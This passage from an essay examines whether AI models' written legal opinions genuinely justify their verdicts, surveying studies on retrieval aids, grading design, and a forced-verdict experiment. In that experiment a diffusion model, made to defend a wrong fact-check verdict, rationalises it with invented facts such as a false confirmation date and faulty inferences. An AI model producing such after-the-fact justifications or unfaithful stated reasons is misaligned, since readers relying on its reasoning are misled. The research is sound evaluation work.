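| Relevant passages from the guide | 80% | 0.68 |
| Map of legal concepts and cases | 87% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90% | 0.71 |
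| Passages and map, combined into a plan | 96% | 0.78 |

Engel and colleagues see this as evidence that legal doctrine constrains models, and suggest that legislators could require models to justify decisions in doctrinal terms. But the outline of the legal test, which comes closest to such a requirement, made no significant difference to the verdicts or the reasoning. The models improved when they received material about earlier cases, and improved most when GPT-5 had first organised that material into a plan that identified the decisive questions and the relevant precedents. GPT-5 had instructions not to assess the case in the plan, but choosing the decisive questions may already be a large part of assessing it.

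The design of the scoring also favours retrieval to some extent. A quarter of the total is for use of precedent and transparency about sources, and a model can hardly cite exact paragraphs of a guide it hasn't received. Scores on these two criteria improved the most. Exact citations help readers, who can look them up, but the higher scores don't show that the arguments became much better. Some of the models that wrote the judgments were also graders.

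Most of the models might have seen the Court's decisions during training, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could not have, because their training data ended before the decisions. With the combined plan, GPT-4o went from 10 correct verdicts out of 13 to all 13, and DeepSeek-R1 improved from 64% to 85%. So memory can't explain the whole improvement, though thirteen cases are too few to say how large it would be elsewhere. Help could also reduce accuracy. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort matched the Court in about 11 of the 13 cases with no help, but in only about 7 with passages from the guide.

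Reasoning scores predicted correct verdicts only weakly here. If we picked one output with a correct verdict and one with an incorrect verdict at random, the correct one would have the higher score about 60% of the time. (This calculation used a version of the score that also counts how well the model used the retrieved material.) Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the Court in all 13 cases and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in only 5, but both had reasoning scores of 0.61.

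### Defending a wrong verdict

In both studies, models wrote respectable reasons for verdicts the Court had rejected, but the models had chosen those verdicts themselves and may have had some grounds for them. A more direct test is to impose a plainly wrong verdict on a model and see what it writes to defend it.

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, did this with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, rather than from left to right, using any text already on either side. An experimenter can therefore write in the verdict and have the model fill in the reasons, or do the reverse.

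The task was fact-checking: LLaDA received a claim with evidence, and had to mark the claim true or false and justify its verdict in roughly 48 tokens. In the forced-verdict test, Devasier wrote in the wrong verdict and left the justification blank for LLaDA to fill in. Another language model then classified the justifications. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the imposed verdict and supported the right one. In 37% it defended the wrong verdict with a logical error, in 13% it invented facts, and the remaining 6% failed in other ways.

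One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett became a Supreme Court justice when she was confirmed on 26 October 2020. The evidence confirmed her appointment but contained no dates. When LLaDA was forced to call the claim false, it wrote that the date was wrong and that she had been confirmed on 26 September. Another claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. The evidence indicated that the region had never been on the Security Council's agenda. When LLaDA was forced to call the claim true, it treated this as proof that the region had been removed from the list.

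This is rationalisation, but it is fairly harmless to a careful reader, who would find the invented date and the bad inference by comparing these justifications with the evidence. So the test shows that this model will often defend a wrong verdict. It doesn't show that the model can defend one well, and there may be no good defence when the evidence settles the question.

Devasier's companion test went the other way, from reasons to verdict. He gave LLaDA the corrupted justifications from the first test, hid words such as "true" and "supported" that would give the answer away, and had it fill in only the verdict. It was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when the justifications were written by people who knew the correct answer. The verdict therefore depended heavily on the reasons, even though LLaDA, left to itself, settled on a verdict within the first few steps. The bad justifications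 mostly pushed it towards "false", and it got only 17.2% of the true claims right. These percentages imply that about 71% of the claims were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have done better.

A model whose verdict depends on its reasons is more trustworthy than one that adds reasons afterwards, but only if the reasons are good. When Devasier made LLaDA write 90% of the justification before choosing a verdict, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the justification led it to change correct verdicts. This result comes from one small model of an unusual type, writing a sentence or two at a time, so the numbers may not carry over to a large model writing an opinion.

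Ruth's case needs another kind of test, because a skilled lawyer can write a decent opinion for either side. An experimenter could tell a model to write one opinion for Paul and one for Ruth, then have lawyers grade both without knowing which verdict the model prefers. The test should include both contested cases and settled ones, such as a case in which the contract names market stalls. If the lawyers gave much lower grades to opinions for the wrong side in settled cases, a good opinion from this model would be evidence for its verdict. If they graded both sides similarly even in those cases, a reader should learn little about the verdict from the quality of the opinion the model published.

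### Whether sound reasons are enough

Some lawyers are already willing to judge a model's opinion by its text. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude entire case files and asked it to write the court's opinion. According to *Generative Misinterpretation*, he accepts the results as authoritative because they read persuasively. The article argues that his experiments instead show that a program can produce persuasive legal writing without doing legal reasoning.

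This is a good reply to anyone who asks only whether an argument is persuasive, but Wasserstrom's standard requires more. A reader who has looked up the precedents, checked the facts and compared the rule with its rivals has tested the argument, and it seems odd to say she must reject it once she learns a model wrote it. The article also says that society accepts judges' opinions because they represent principled reasoning from the legal sources to a conclusion. If Hutcheson described hard cases correctly, many judges' opinions don't represent such reasoning either.

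Some legal scholars think a model's text could never be a judicial opinion, however much it improved. They argue that giving reasons is part of deciding. A judge may not choose a result she can't justify, and while she is deciding she must already be guided by the standards she will cite. They consider an opinion written for a verdict reached in some other way a pretence. On this view, a judge must also understand the rule she follows, not just produce results that agree with it, and where the law leaves a choice open, she must make that choice herself and answer for it. These scholars argue that models predict text without understanding the facts or the law, so they never make a judicial decision and their "reasons" have nothing to justify.

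The first part of this argument fits judges' reports that they sometimes can't write an opinion justifying the verdict they have reached. It also sets a strict standard, which the opinion Hutcheson wrote to support his hunch about the patent would fail. The last step is weak. If a model's lack of understanding leads to bad arguments, readers can find them, and the question becomes how often the model makes them. If the arguments are good, the lack of understanding may be a reason not to make the model a judge, but it isn't a reason to think that Paul should lose. The argument is therefore about who may decide Ruth's case, whereas Wasserstrom's was about whether the decision is justified.

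People who object to opinions written by models often combine several complaints that need different evidence. One is that the reasons are poor. GPT-5.4's vague conclusions support this, as does Linna and Linna's point that retrieving more documents won't give a model the meaning of "reasonable" in a new situation. But this complaint is about particular models and might not apply to a better one.

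Another complaint is that the model doesn't mean what it writes. As Golding held about judges, this hardly matters for an argument that Ruth's lawyer can check completely. It matters more when a reader has to trust a finding, such as that Paul's cousin was believable. For a model, it is then more useful to investigate whether the stated reasons are faithful, which doesn't require deciding whether models mean anything. We can't settle that by reading the text. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, and OpenAI charged for them without showing them.

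Accountability is a separate problem that perfect reasons would not solve. Linna and Linna write that the parties, appeal courts and the public must be able to scrutinise every step of a decision. Since a small change to a prompt can change the outcome, they think the parties should be able to see and challenge the prompt and the choice of model, much as they can challenge an expert witness's choice of instrument. If a human judge signs the model's draft, Ruth has someone to hold responsible. Engel and colleagues report that courts in Shenzhen already use models to draft decisions for a judge to check, but expect overworked judges to be tempted to trust the drafts. Linna and Linna would use models for simple, repetitive disputes, where a person can easily verify the details, and as a "sparring partner" for human experts in complex ones. The second role suits Ruth's case, because a judge leaning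 towards Paul could ask the model for the best opinion against him.

The next baker can rely on an opinion only if later courts follow it. If a court adopts and publishes a model's opinion, and other courts treat it as a precedent, it can guide her as well as a judge's opinion can. If each court asks a model to decide anew, she may learn little from the published reasons, because the next run could start from a different rule. An experimenter could test whether a model follows its own opinion by giving it the one it wrote in Ruth's case, followed by a new dispute about a seller who delivers bread to people's doors. If the opinion forbade selling the same goods to the same customers by any means, the seller should lose, even if the experimenter changes the facts so that she is poor and the buyer is rude.
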